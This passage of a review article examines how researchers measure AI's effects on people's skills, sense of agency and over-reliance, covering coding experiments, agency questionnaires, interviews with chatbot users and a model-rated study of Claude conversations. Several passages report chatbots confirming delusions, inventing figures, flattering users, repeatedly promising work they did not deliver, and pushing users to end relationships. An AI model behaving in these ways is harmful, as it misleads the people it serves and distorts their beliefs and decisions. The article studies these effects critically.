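| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% |
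| Had it debug or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the control group. What people asked for seems to have mattered more than how much of the code the AI wrote, since both the best and the fourth-best groups had it write their code. But the groups are tiny, and a programmer who is already good at fixing errors can do that alone and ask only about concepts. Contractor and Reyes found a similar pattern, in which students who had AI write for them lost their advantage within a week. Only about 9% of the AI users, probably around seven students, worked that way.

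*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles without AI before and after a phase in which they could ask for its help, so the researchers could account for differences in initial skill. People who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone. Participants also used the AI more when it cost less. Varying the cost is a promising method because researchers can change how much people rely on AI, rather than leaving that entirely to the participants, and then compare the groups' later scores.

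Evidence over longer periods is mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025, and looked for signs of AI use in their practice records. Skill grew more slowly among users with stronger signs of AI use, except among those who had been on teams for two elite contests, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) and the International Olympiad in Informatics. Among newer users who reached the ICPC, those who shifted more towards AI did better without it. The paper suggests that such contests select people who use AI to support their practice rather than replace it. If so, the positive result is weak evidence about other users, since anyone whose skills had suffered would probably not have qualified. Among the customer support agents, those who followed the AI's suggestions more closely also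 had larger gains in productivity.

How much people rely on AI is therefore a poor guide to their later skill. Whether they still do the part of the work they need to practise seems to matter more, although no experiment described here randomly assigned people to different ways of using the same chatbot.

These comparisons also measure the effects of reliance in general rather than over-reliance. The assistant in Liu, Christian and colleagues' study had the correct solutions, and the one in Shen and Tamkin's study could write correct code, so people who copied from them were mostly accepting good answers. To test whether over-reliance is linked to loss of skill, researchers would need to plant errors in an AI system's output, record how often each person accepts them, and compare that with the change in the person's unaided performance over months or years. A hospital could do this with its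 radiologists, but it would need to test their unaided reading before introducing the system to get a true baseline.

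## Measures of agency in the laboratory and in daily life

Testing a radiologist without AI can show whether she can still read a scan, but not whether her decisions are her own. Psychologists who study agency usually ask people how much control they feel, or infer the feeling from how people perceive time. Researchers who study chatbots have interviewed users about their lives and used an AI model to rate users' conversations. In the interviews, heavy users mostly said they had gained agency, while the ratings suggest that some users risk losing it.

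### Felt control as a questionnaire score

Psychologists divide the sense of agency into a feeling and a judgement. *Predictive processes linking sense of agency and fatigue* describes the feeling of agency as the immediate sense of control that accompanies a voluntary action, and the judgement of agency as a person's later, conscious conclusion about whether she caused something. Beliefs and context affect the judgement more than the feeling.

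The best-known questionnaire, *The Sense of Agency Scale*, measures a general form of that judgement. Tapal, Oren and colleagues (2017) wrote 36 statements about having or lacking control and kept 13 for a first analysis with 236 students in Israel. They dropped two more before testing the scale on 408 adults. People rate each statement, such as "I am in full control of what I do" or "My actions just happen without my intention", from 1 to 7.

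Tapal and colleagues expected a single factor but found two, which they called positive and negative agency. The two correlated at only −.38, so people who feel in control don't always reject statements about lacking it. Tapal and colleagues suggest that negative agency is a separate feeling of helplessness. But the wording could have produced the split, because the positive items all express control and the negative items all express a lack of it. People who tend to agree with statements would score high on both factors, which would weaken the negative correlation. The belief that events are unpredictable correlated positively with both negative agency (.24) and positive agency (.12, which could be chance), as one would expect if some people tend to agree more than others.

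*A German translation and validation of the sense of agency scale* (Bart, Wenke and Rieger, 2023) found the same two factors. *A Turkish translation and validation of the Sense of Agency Scale (SoAS-TR)* (Çakmak, Uygun and colleagues, 2026) tested the scale on 316 adults. Translations can't settle whether the two factors result from the wording if they keep the same mixture of positive and negative statements.

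Tapal and colleagues wanted the scale to measure control over one's own body, thoughts and surroundings separately from success in getting what one wants. Its moderate correlations with related measures suggest that it largely does. Positive agency correlated at .43 with willingness to make an effort, .49 with belief in free will, and −.35 with the belief that outside forces control one's outcomes.

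That separation makes the scale a poor measure of agency lost to AI. A radiologist who adopts every marking the system makes still moves her own hand, intends each click and accepts responsibility for the report. She could truthfully agree with nearly all the positive items. Tapal and colleagues designed the scale to measure a lasting trait, and scores two months apart correlated at .78 for positive agency and .74 for negative agency. That stability is useful for comparing people, but it gives little reason to expect scores to change when a hospital introduces an AI system.

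Researchers can adapt the items to a particular machine. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people to imagine using four household robots and to rate each on six items based on the scale, from 1 to 5. Their model's coefficients imply the following differences from a robot that the user operates by remote control:

| Robot | Change in felt agency |
|---|---|
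| Acts by itself, following what the user has taught it | −0.87 |
| Acts by itself, following the manufacturer's program | −1.88 |
| A hired professional operates it remotely | −2.00 |

Who decided what the robot should do mattered more to participants' ratings of control than whether the robot acted by itself. This suggests that people may feel in charge of an autonomous system if they have set its rules, which could be useful to designers of AI systems. However, none of the participants used the robots. The description of the remote-controlled robot also told them that they had "full control" over its motions, so their ratings may partly reflect what they had read.

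### Timing an action and its effect

People may be unable or unwilling to report how much control they feel, so psychologists have looked for indirect measures. The most popular is intentional binding, in which people judge a voluntary action and its effect to be closer together in time than they were.

In a common version of the experiment, a person watches a hand sweep quickly around a clock face, presses a key when she likes, and hears a tone 250 milliseconds later. She then reports where the hand was when she pressed the key or when she heard the tone. In other trials she only presses the key or only hears the tone, which gives a baseline for each judgement. Suppose that, compared with the baselines, she places the key press 15 milliseconds later and the tone 45 milliseconds earlier. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* calls the first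 shift action binding and the second outcome binding. Together they shorten the gap she perceives to 190 milliseconds, so her total binding is 60 milliseconds. Other experimenters ask people to estimate the length of the gap directly.

Haggard and colleagues discovered the effect by comparing intended and unintended movements. As *Attribution of Intentional Causation Influences the Perception of Observed Movements* explains, people perceived a key press and its tone as closer together in time when they had pressed the key actively than when the movement was passive. Many psychologists took this to mean that intention produces the binding, and began to use its size to measure the sense of agency. Researchers soon applied the method to automation. Tapal and colleagues describe an experiment by Berberian and colleagues in which people navigated a simulated aircraft with control ranging from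 fully manual to fully automatic. Binding varied with how much manual control people perceived they had.

The original comparison confounds intention with belief about causation. Someone whose finger is moved passively has not intended the movement, but she also has less reason to think that she caused the tone. Binding could therefore depend mostly on beliefs about cause and effect, and little on intention.

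Later experiments mostly support the causal explanation. In *The developmental profile of temporal binding*, children and adults estimated the delay between two events in three conditions: they caused the second event themselves, the experimenter caused it, or the two events were unrelated. The delay seemed shorter in both causal conditions, so binding does not require an action of one's own. Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, note that binding also occurs when the delay is unpredictable or longer than a second, which is hard to explain if binding depends on the brain's predictions about the body's movements. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* argues that the early experiments had methodological flaws, and cites newer ones that found comparable binding without any intended action and in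 which any effect of intention was small.

*A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* shows how a causal belief could shift perceived time. People sense the timing of events only roughly, so they combine this evidence with their expectation of how long a cause takes to produce its effect. If they judge that the key press caused the tone, their estimate of the gap moves towards the expected delay, whether or not they meant to press the key. The model can also explain why the gap sometimes seems longer when magnetic stimulation of the brain forces a movement, since this may happen if people perceive the movement late.

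Some evidence still suggests that one's own actions matter. In the developmental study, the odds of giving a longer estimate were 1.26 times as high when the experimenter caused the event as when the participant did. In *Mine is Earlier than Yours*, Haering and Kiesel (2012) seated pairs of people at connected computers, where a key press made two coloured shapes appear up to 50 milliseconds apart. People tended to see the shape they believed they had caused as appearing earlier. But both explanations allow for an effect of believing oneself to be the cause. People may also time their own key presses more accurately than someone else's. *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action* concludes that control over when an event occurs may be enough to produce binding, and leaves open whether binding has anything to do with agency.

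A binding score probably reflects mainly what a person thinks caused what. On that reading, Berberian and colleagues found that people running a more automated aircraft saw themselves as causing less. That perception was accurate and is perhaps worth measuring, but it is different from deferring to a machine. When a radiologist clicks "accept" and the AI's report appears on the screen, her click has caused it to appear just as surely as if she had written the report herself, so her binding should be about as strong in either case.

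According to Tapal and colleagues, researchers have also repeatedly found that binding does not correlate with people's answers to direct questions about control in the same task, although the result may depend on which measures they use. Indirect and direct measures can even give opposite results. Tapal and colleagues describe a study of people with obsessive-compulsive disorder in which Gentsch and colleagues used an indirect measure other than binding. They measured how much the brain's response to an image is reduced when the person produced the image herself. The reduction was smaller in these patients than in other people, which suggests less agency, yet the patients rated their control over the images more highly.

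### What daily users say they have gained

Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to cover what most people mean by running their own lives, which neither the scale nor the clock experiment does. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* reports their study of 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025. The researchers, from Google and the consultancy Gemic, defined agency as the ability to take meaningful action to shape the world, and distinguished a person's general feeling of capacity from the sense of agency that psychologists study. Participants first recorded videos about three notable experiences with AI. The researchers then interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work, often looking through their recent chats together, and interviewed 12 of them again later.

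The most common report was of increased agency, which Beacock and colleagues sorted into five kinds:

- **Instrumental:** getting tasks done, such as identifying a part of a broken door from a photograph.
- **Cognitive:** organising thoughts and developing opinions.
- **Affective:** understanding and managing emotions.
- **Relational:** dealing with other people. One salesman used AI to work out people's personalities from their LinkedIn profiles.
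- **Structural:** finding one's way through institutions. A parent learned enough about autism services to judge whether clinicians knew their subject.

Structural gains were less common than the other kinds. Most people reported more than one kind, and some described changes to their whole lives. Rhonda, a business owner, felt that AI had taken her from fulfilling 60% of her potential to over 80%.

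These feelings persisted after serious failures. Rhonda's chatbot repeatedly promised her a presentation for investors and then, ten hours before the meeting, failed to produce it, but she did not consider giving up the chatbot. A medical student who received investment advice containing an invented figure said he had never trusted the chatbot. Beacock and colleagues conclude that people were judging AI by what it did for them rather than by how reliable it was. If so, continued heavy use is poor evidence that users trust AI, and even poorer evidence that they believe what they read.

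Many of the same people were worried. Travis, who used AI for data analysis, had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum and feared that he was "getting dumb". Valerie, who could take two-hour lunches because AI saved her time, worried that it would make it harder to improve herself. Others feared addiction or a reputation for laziness. People who felt more capable in their own lives generally felt no more able to influence the labour market, government or AI itself. A single score for felt agency would hide these differences, such as the one between Travis's instrumental gain and the cognitive loss he feared.

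Felt gains also depended on people's circumstances and were largest among those with little stability. Angela, who was working several jobs after losing a parent and growing apart from friends and family, called her chatbot her "advisor" and her "big sister". She credited it with reversing her prediabetes, helping her leave her partner and getting an abusive manager fired. Nathan, a teacher with a close network of friends, used AI mainly to save time and felt no broader change. Isaac, who said his upbringing had already given him a strong sense of control, reported no gain. Self-doubt mattered too. Lila kept revising emails with a chatbot, then blamed herself for the wasted time and believed its writing was better than hers.

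Beacock and colleagues warn that some gains may be illusory, or may be boosts to confidence without new skills or material benefits. AI could also help people now while weakening their abilities later. The study could not test these possibilities. It did not measure people's abilities before they used AI, and it could not show whether Charmaine, who credited AI with her higher pay, would have received the same raise without it. The study recruited daily users, so it missed anyone who had felt diminished by AI and stopped using it. The balance of gains and losses would probably be less favourable among everyone who has tried a chatbot. Google funded the research and sells a chatbot, though most participants mainly used ChatGPT.

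### Rating conversations from outside

Sharma and colleagues looked for losses of agency in conversation transcripts rather than self-reports, using 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model screened out conversations with little relevance, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three scales measure disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation will distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The other four measure amplifying factors, which may make such distortion more likely but are not disempowering in themselves.

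| Scale | What a severe rating means | Moderate or severe conversations analysed |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | The AI confirms delusions or gives fabricated information | 7,200 |
| Value judgement distortion potential | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the AI | 7,883 |
| Action distortion potential | The user hands over many decisions across different areas of life | 13,172 |
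| Authority projection | The user submits to the AI as a master or divine authority | 539 |
| Attachment | The user's identity is bound up with the AI | 4,150 |
| Reliance and dependency | The user cannot function without the AI | 3,850 |
| Vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis | 31,222 |

Severe disempowerment potential was rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, and the other two each occurred in between 0.01% and 0.076%. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

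To check the classifier, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because on a four-level scale a classifier that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". With only one human rater, the check also can't show whether two people would agree. At best it shows that Opus applies the definitions much as that person did, which is evidence of reliability more than of validity.

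Fifty conversations are also too few to confirm a rate below one in a thousand. Suppose that 0.03% of conversations are truly severe, and that the classifier catches 90% of them but also wrongly labels one in 2,000 of the others as severe. The measured rate would be 0.077%, almost exactly the published figure, but about two-thirds of the severe labels would be wrong. Many of the mislabelled conversations would probably be moderate cases rated one level too high. The true rate could also be higher than the published one, because in a separate test the screening model discarded about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential. Sharma and colleagues say their figures are not precise estimates.

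Authority projection is supposed to mean that a user places the AI above herself. But in the second most common pattern among the flagged conversations, users placed themselves above the AI by having it call them "Master" or act as their servant. Under its instructions, the classifier should have rated these cases "none".

### How far the ratings overlap

If the three kinds of disempowerment potential usually occurred together, that might be evidence of a general loss of agency. Sharma and colleagues' main results show how often each kind occurs but not how often they occur together. Their instructions told raters that action and value judgement distortion "frequently co-occur" and to record both. For example, if the AI advises someone to take a job because it pays more, and she has never said that pay matters most to her, the advice counts as both. A correlation between these two ratings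 would therefore partly reflect the instructions, much as overlapping items inflate correlations between questionnaires.

Other instructions tend to lower the correlation between the ratings. For example, telling a user that she has ADHD can count only as reality distortion, while telling her that she deserves better counts as a value judgement. Such rules help raters to be consistent, but they also mean that a low correlation would not show that the harms are separate in people's lives.

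The amplifying factors have the same problem. Disempowerment potential became steadily more common as ratings for reliance and dependency rose. But being unable to make basic daily decisions without the AI is a sign of both severe reliance and severe action distortion. The same model also rated each transcript on all seven scales, so a user who seemed troubled overall could have received higher ratings on every scale, as seems to have happened with children's general opinion of a classmate in Campbell and Fiske's example.

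The reliance rating is better than most dependence questionnaires in one respect. Its instructions tell the rater not to treat long conversations or frequent use as evidence of dependency, and to consider what happens when the AI is unavailable. But a transcript can't show that directly, so the rating depends on what users choose to say about it.

The ratings were not designed to measure deskilling. A student who has Claude write a science paper and submits it as her own is rated "none" for action distortion because the topic does not involve her values, while an ethics paper is rated "mild". The instructions also exclude wrong code and calculations from reality distortion. The ratings could therefore stay low in a workplace where people accepted faulty output every day and were forgetting how to do their jobs.

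### Why potential is not loss

A severe rating is based on a conversation, and researchers usually don't know what the user did next. Someone may ask Claude for the exact words of a breakup message, reply "perfect" and then never send it. Sharma and colleagues compare disempowerment potential to the power of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what she knows about her health. Whether this power harms the patient depends on how the doctor uses it.

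They also looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred, such as a user describing acting on a false belief or regretting having sent a message the AI wrote. Signs of actual reality distortion appeared in 0.048% of conversations and signs of actual action distortion in 0.018%. They found no signs of actual value judgement distortion. So at most about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, and about 2% of those with action distortion potential, contained any such sign. Actual distortion could be much more common, because few people return to the same conversation to report a regret, and someone who still believes a delusion has no reason to report one.

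Rates per conversation are also a poor guide to rates per person. If severe reality distortion occurred at random across conversations, someone who had 500 conversations in a year would have nearly a one-in-three chance of experiencing it at least once. If it is concentrated among a few people with persistent delusions, far fewer users are affected, but much more seriously. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so they could not tell which pattern is closer to the truth.

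### When feeling and outside judgement disagree

Users seem to like conversations with disempowerment potential. In a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, about 80% of the ratings were positive. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential of each of the three kinds. People who choose to give feedback are not typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious answer. Still, if users experienced these conversations as a loss of control, one would expect lower ratings.

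Approval was also above average where there were signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and well below average where there were signs that a user had acted against their own values. This contrast is less informative than it seems because the classifier was partly selecting for satisfied users in the first case and dissatisfied users in the second. It counted gratitude to Claude for opening the user's eyes as a sign of a false belief, and regret as a sign of an action against the user's values.

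The same events could easily count as a gain in one study and a risk in the other. Angela says a chatbot helped her leave her partner. Sharma and colleagues flag, among other patterns, an AI calling people's partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and users ending relationships because of this. We don't know what Angela's chatbot told her, but a rater reading a similar conversation might well record distortion of both the user's values and her actions. The most extreme results in both studies also came from people in difficulty. Felt gains were largest among people with unstable lives, and disempowerment potential rose with vulnerability.

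One reason to trust the user is that Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment in terms of a person's authentic values, which, as they acknowledge, a transcript usually doesn't reveal. Angela knows what her relationship was like, what she had wanted for years, and whom else she could have asked. A rater sees one conversation and may think she suddenly deferred to the AI when she had long considered the decision. Asking for firm advice is also an ordinary way to exercise agency, as when someone hires a lawyer. A rater who counts it as a loss of agency may be favoring people who deliberate without AI, which is easier for those with time and supportive friends.

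An outside rater's judgement of whether a reply is disempowering can depend heavily on phrasing. In a side experiment, Sharma and colleagues used a model to grade alternative replies to invented users. In one example, a parent asks whether to give a screaming three-year-old ten more minutes of television, and both replies advise against it. The model graded only the first as disempowering, apparently because the second added that the parent knows the child best. Most parents would probably have acted the same way after reading either reply.

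The argument for using an outside judge is that AI can change a person's feeling of agency as well as the agency that feeling is supposed to measure. Someone whose chatbot has confirmed that intelligence agencies are following her may feel that she finally understands her life. Most of the users with signs of actual reality distortion expressed continued belief rather than regret, even though the consequences included lost money, damaged relationships and legal trouble. In such cases, felt agency is least accurate where the harm is greatest. Flattery could have a similar but milder effect. Sheilagh, a musician in the ethnography, felt that her chatbot was "invested in my growth", and she would have felt just as confident if its praise had been undeserved.

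Agency involves both forming one's own goals and acting on them effectively, and the two criteria suit different parts of it. Whether the agencies are following someone is a question of fact, so her feeling of control should count for nothing against the evidence. The same applies to a radiologist's confidence that she would notice the system's errors, because someone can plant errors and count how many she catches. Whether to leave a partner depends on what a person cares about, so an outside rater should need strong evidence, such as goals she had stated earlier, before overruling her. Even that evidence may not be decisive, because people are allowed to change their minds.

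Researchers could test the value of each kind of evidence by following the same people with both methods. Sharma and colleagues call for user interviews and analysis of several conversations per person, and Beacock and colleagues call for surveys, experiments and analysis of conversation logs. Participants could write down their goals before they start using a chatbot and say a year later, without its help, which of their decisions they still endorse. If people whose conversations had high ratings for value judgement or action distortion still endorsed those decisions, and had come closer to their written goals, the ratings would mostly reflect a dislike of people taking advice. If they had moved away from those goals while feeling more capable than ever, that feeling would be a poor measure of their agency.

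## Whether the different measures agree

Few researchers have measured the same harm in the same people by two methods. When they have, people's reports of how much they relied on an AI agree moderately with their behaviour if they are asked right after the task, and weakly if they are asked earlier. Nearly all of this evidence concerns trust and over-reliance. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for lost skill, and for agency, researchers have compared only measures of the feeling of control.

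### Reported and observed over-reliance

The most direct comparison is in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, a University of Florida study in which 50 computing students worked through 14 Python problems, each with a recommendation from a chatbot. The researchers planted errors, such as a wrong loop condition, in six of the recommendations. Each student's over-reliance score was the share of those six that the student followed. After the task, students also rated their own over-reliance by answering four items about habits such as using AI suggestions immediately and checking them against their own knowledge.

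The students' self-ratings correlated at .355 with their behaviour. That is well above the average correlations of 0 to .20 that Dang and colleagues report for other traits, although with 50 students the true correlation could be from about .08 to .58. On this evidence, the students had some idea of how much they had over-relied.

The self-assessment does less well on discriminant validity. Students' trust in the chatbot, also rated after the task, correlated at .441 with the same over-reliance score, and their satisfaction with it correlated at .348. Trust therefore predicted over-reliance about as well as the self-assessment did. The sample is too small to show which of the three scales predicts over-reliance best, but nothing suggests that the self-assessment measured anything more specific than a good opinion of the chatbot.

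None of the six scales that students completed before the task, including general trust in AI and need for cognition, was significantly related to over-reliance. The paper suggests that over-reliance develops during the interaction. That may be right, but a study of this size would miss a true correlation of .20 about 70% of the time.

The study also gives a reason to score over-reliance and under-reliance separately. Programming knowledge correlated at .370 with appropriate reliance, but that score combines responses to eight good recommendations and six bad ones, so the correlation alone doesn't show that knowledgeable students caught the chatbot's errors. Knowledge correlated at −.439 with rejecting good advice and not significantly with accepting bad advice, so it seems to have helped mainly by making students more willing to follow the chatbot when it was right.

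*Trust and Cognitive Shifts* (Shodunke and Olayemi, 2026) found less agreement, concluding that students' ratings of AI's influence did not consistently match their behaviour. Twenty-one engineering students answered open questions, such as whether a statement can be true if nobody can prove it. They then saw an answer from the AI tool they trusted most and could revise their own. They did so in only two of 45 opportunities, and only one of those revisions moved close to the AI's wording.

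Only two of the 45 outcomes were revisions, which limits how strongly revising could correlate with students' ratings of how influenced they felt. If the ratings were normally distributed, the correlation could not exceed about .46, even if both revisions came from the students who felt most influenced. Revising an essay also takes work, so a student who found the AI's answer convincing might have left her essay unchanged to save time.

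### Trust and following advice

Larger studies have compared behaviour with trust rather than with self-reported over-reliance. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to judge eight factual claims with an AI fact-checker that was wrong about half of them. For each claim, participants chose to use the AI's verdict or do more research. Afterwards they completed a ten-item trust scale. Trust scores correlated at .425 with how often participants used the AI's verdict.

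Most of the scale's items are about whether the AI is competent, honest and well-intentioned, so the .425 figure links an attitude to a behaviour and doesn't show that two measures of reliance agree. The behavioural score counts correct verdicts as well as wrong ones, so it doesn't measure over-reliance.

The paper also contains a puzzle. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation, and within those groups Warren and colleagues report negative correlations between trust and agreement: −.35, −.17 and −.35. Pooling groups can reverse a correlation if one group is much higher than the others on both measures. The size of that effect depends on how much the groups differ:

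pooled correlation = r_within × √[(1 − a)(1 − b)] + r_between × √(a × b)

Here a and b are the shares of the variance in trust and in agreement that lie between the groups. The three groups barely differed on either measure. Average trust was 33.4, 33.9 and 32.0 on a scale from 10 to 50, and participants used the AI's verdict 52%, 58% and 54% of the time. The paper's significance tests imply that a and b are about .01 and .02, so the last term cannot exceed about .01. If the correlations within groups average −.29, the pooled correlation must be between about −.30 and −.27, so pooling the groups cannot have produced +.425.

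One set of figures must therefore be wrong, probably the negative one. A regression in the same passage supports the positive figure, and the three negative correlations average −.29, exactly what Warren and colleagues report for trust and use of the underlying evidence. The negative correlations most likely describe that relationship and were mislabelled.

The same study allows another comparison of self-report and behaviour. Participants could open two pieces of evidence for each claim, and the software recorded whether they did. Without an explanation from the AI, 83% of people opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups given one. Yet all three groups said they had used the evidence in about the same share of their decisions (68%, 65% and 71%). The self-reports alone would not have shown this large difference in checking, although opening a document isn't the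 same as using it.

Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning trust in AI research*, found a much weaker link between trust and behaviour. They had 149 people judge patterns of geometric shapes with AI recommendations, and varied the timing and length of a trust questionnaire. Answering the questionnaire did not change what people did next, which suggests that researchers can use both kinds of measure together. But the correlations between trust and dependence on the AI were "notably low". Participants' behaviour matched how reliable the researchers had told them the system was.

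That instruction may explain part of the contrast with Warren and colleagues. If nearly everyone adjusts to a stated level of reliability, little variation remains for trust to explain. Timing may also matter, since Schrills and colleagues asked about trust before a block of decisions rather than after all of them. The table lists the correlations, including those from Skitka's flight simulator experiment.

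| Study | People | What they reported | When | What they did | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* | 50 | Own over-reliance | After | Followed wrong advice | .355 |
| Same | 50 | Trust in the chatbot | After | Followed wrong advice | .441 |
| Same | 50 | General trust in AI | Before | Followed wrong advice | Not significant |
| Warren and colleagues | 208 | Trust in the AI | After | Followed any advice | .425 |
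| Schrills and colleagues | 149 | Trust in the AI | Before a block | Followed any advice | "Notably low" |
| Skitka, first experiment | 39 | Off-loading responsibility to the aid | After | Followed wrong instructions | .66 |
| Same | 39 | Off-loading responsibility to the aid | After | Missed unannounced events | .44 |

The higher correlations all come from questions about a particular system that people had just used. As in Skitka's experiment, what people did may have shaped their answers, so these correlations are weak evidence that a general questionnaire could predict who will over-rely.

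Even where trust predicts reliance, the same factor can affect them differently. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people decided whether a fictional city should approve a budget that experts recommended, and a chatbot then argued against the experts. People who trusted the chatbot more were more likely to follow it. But people who rated their own AI literacy higher trusted its competence less and were still more likely to follow it. If trust and reliance were one construct, they should not differ in opposite directions with self-rated literacy. Because the budget had no correct answer, the study provides evidence about reliance but not over-reliance.

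*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) offers one reason why trust and reliance differ. The eight graduate students interviewed trusted teaching assistants but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They distrusted AI but used it constantly because nobody would judge them. Eight interviews can't show how common this is, and the students' reliance was self-reported rather than observed.

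### The offloading score

Accepting or rejecting advice is a poor description of how someone writes a program with an AI tool over several hours. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, propose a measure for such work, based on how much of it the tool saved the person from doing. They calculate it as follows:

1. Software records the person's clicks, typing and screenshots.
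2. Language models turn the recording into a list of n steps, such as "modify the page layout", and mark the ones that involved AI.
3. For each marked step, a language model writes out the steps an average person would have needed to reach the same result without AI.
4. Putting those steps in place of the marked ones gives an imagined workflow of m steps. The offloading score is (m − n)/m.

Suppose a programmer finishes a task in eight steps, two of them with AI. The language model estimates that those two would have taken four and three steps by hand. The imagined workflow without AI then has 6 + 7 = 13 steps, and her score is (13 − 8)/13, or .38. If she also spends three steps testing the program herself, both totals rise by three and the score falls to 5/16, or .31. Checking therefore lowers the score, but it would not change a count of prompts.

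To validate the offloading score, Padmakumar and colleagues recruited 40 freelance programmers to build web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research had found that time pressure makes people rely more on tools, so a valid measure should be higher in the one-hour group. The offloading score averaged .451 in that group and .308 in the other (p = .018), which is 46% higher, although the paper's abstract gives 43%. The two groups did not differ significantly in the number of AI interactions, the share of time spent with AI tools, the share of code attributed to AI or self-reported mental workload.

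The advantage over other measures is less clear than this suggests. The share of code attributed to AI was almost three times as high under time pressure (15.2% versus 5.2%, p = .072), and with 40 people, a result that just reaches significance isn't reliably better than one that just misses it. A much simpler measure, the share of steps involving AI, also distinguished the groups (16.4% in the one-hour group versus 9.7% in the four-hour group, p = .03). Counting those steps doesn't require anyone to imagine an alternative workflow.

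The study also does not show that self-reports of reliance fail, because the self-report in the comparison was a workload questionnaire, which measures how demanding a task felt. A programmer could hand half of her work to the tool and still find the task exhausting. Padmakumar and colleagues also asked participants how the thinking had been divided between them and the tool, and those answers would make a fairer comparison.

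The groups averaged almost the same number of AI-assisted steps (17 and 18), but the one-hour group did fewer steps by hand (132 versus 157). Some of its higher scores could therefore come from skipping polishing and testing for lack of time, rather than from a greater inclination to turn to AI. However, the groups did differ in how they used the AI's output. The one-hour group reused it directly in 25.6% of interactions, compared with 11.9% in the four-hour group.

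Padmakumar and colleagues cite Campbell and Fiske in support of two further checks. Scores fell when they removed AI-assisted steps from the recordings, and stayed stable when they reworded steps or used a different language model. These checks are useful for testing the calculation, but not convergent or discriminant validity. The score counts the effects of AI-assisted steps, so removing those steps was almost bound to lower it.

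One result in the study links reliance to a second outcome. After the task, participants answered ten questions about how their own program worked, and their scores correlated with offloading at −.145. With 40 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −.44 to .17. Padmakumar and colleagues report that the correlation strengthens to −.440 without a cluster of about 30% of participants, who offloaded a good deal and still understood their programs well. Removing them was bound to strengthen the correlation, because they contradict the expected relationship. They are also worth studying separately, because 5 of these 11 participants said they had used AI for features they did not know how to build, and some may have learned from it.

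An offloading score is best understood as a measure of delegation, and a more informative one than hours of use. A high score alone is not evidence of over-reliance, because it does not reflect whether the AI's output was right, and someone may sensibly hand over tedious work.

### Misjudging one's own performance

Self-report and behaviour can also disagree in a way that a correlation doesn't show. If every radiologist thinks she catches four more errors than she does, the radiologists' estimates will correlate perfectly with their real scores, even though all the estimates are too high.

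Robin Welsch and colleagues found an error of this kind among people using AI for logic problems from the American law school admission test. According to Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, 246 people in the first study used AI on 20 problems. They scored three points higher than a norm population but overestimated their scores by four points. A second study of 452 people replicated the findings. Most participants rarely sent more than one prompt per problem, so they had little opportunity to notice the AI's mistakes.

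The first study compared AI users with a norm population rather than a randomly assigned control group, so it can't show that AI caused the overestimation. People also overestimate themselves on such tests without AI, and the weakest performers normally do so most, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) points out that this pattern weakened or disappeared among the AI users. If AI users at every level of performance overestimated themselves by a similar amount, their self-ratings might still put them in roughly the right order while being too high for nearly everyone.

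People with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately. Yazan and colleagues also found that people who rated their own AI literacy higher relied more on AI. These findings are a reason not to treat a high score on a literacy questionnaire as evidence that someone will use AI carefully.

People also misjudge how much AI helps them. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) reports that AI always reduced the effort a task took but not always the time, and that tasks felt shorter because they were easier. *The efficiency-gain illusion* reports that people underestimate how often AI is used and overestimate its benefits on simple tasks. Surveys that ask workers how often they use AI, or how many hours it saves them, may therefore be poor at separating the effects of use from those of over-reliance.

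### Whether noisy tests explain the low correlations

Defenders of questionnaires have a good reply to low correlations, which is that behavioural tests are often so noisy that nothing could correlate strongly with them. Researchers can estimate what the correlation would be without the noise by turning the standard formula round:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

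If a questionnaire with a reliability of .85 and a test with a reliability of .40 correlate at .20, the correlation corrected for unreliability is .20/√(.85 × .40), or about .34. The correction raises their shared variance from 4% to about 12%, which is still far less than one would expect from two measures of the same thing. It also widens the range of plausible values. With 200 people, that range is .06 to .33 before correction and .11 to .57 after.

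A test can have low reliability even if the experiment behind it works beautifully. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, explain that "reliable" has two meanings. For an experimenter, a reliable effect is one that nearly everybody shows, so that it replicates. For someone comparing individuals, a reliable measure is one that puts people in the same order each time:

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance + variance between sessions)

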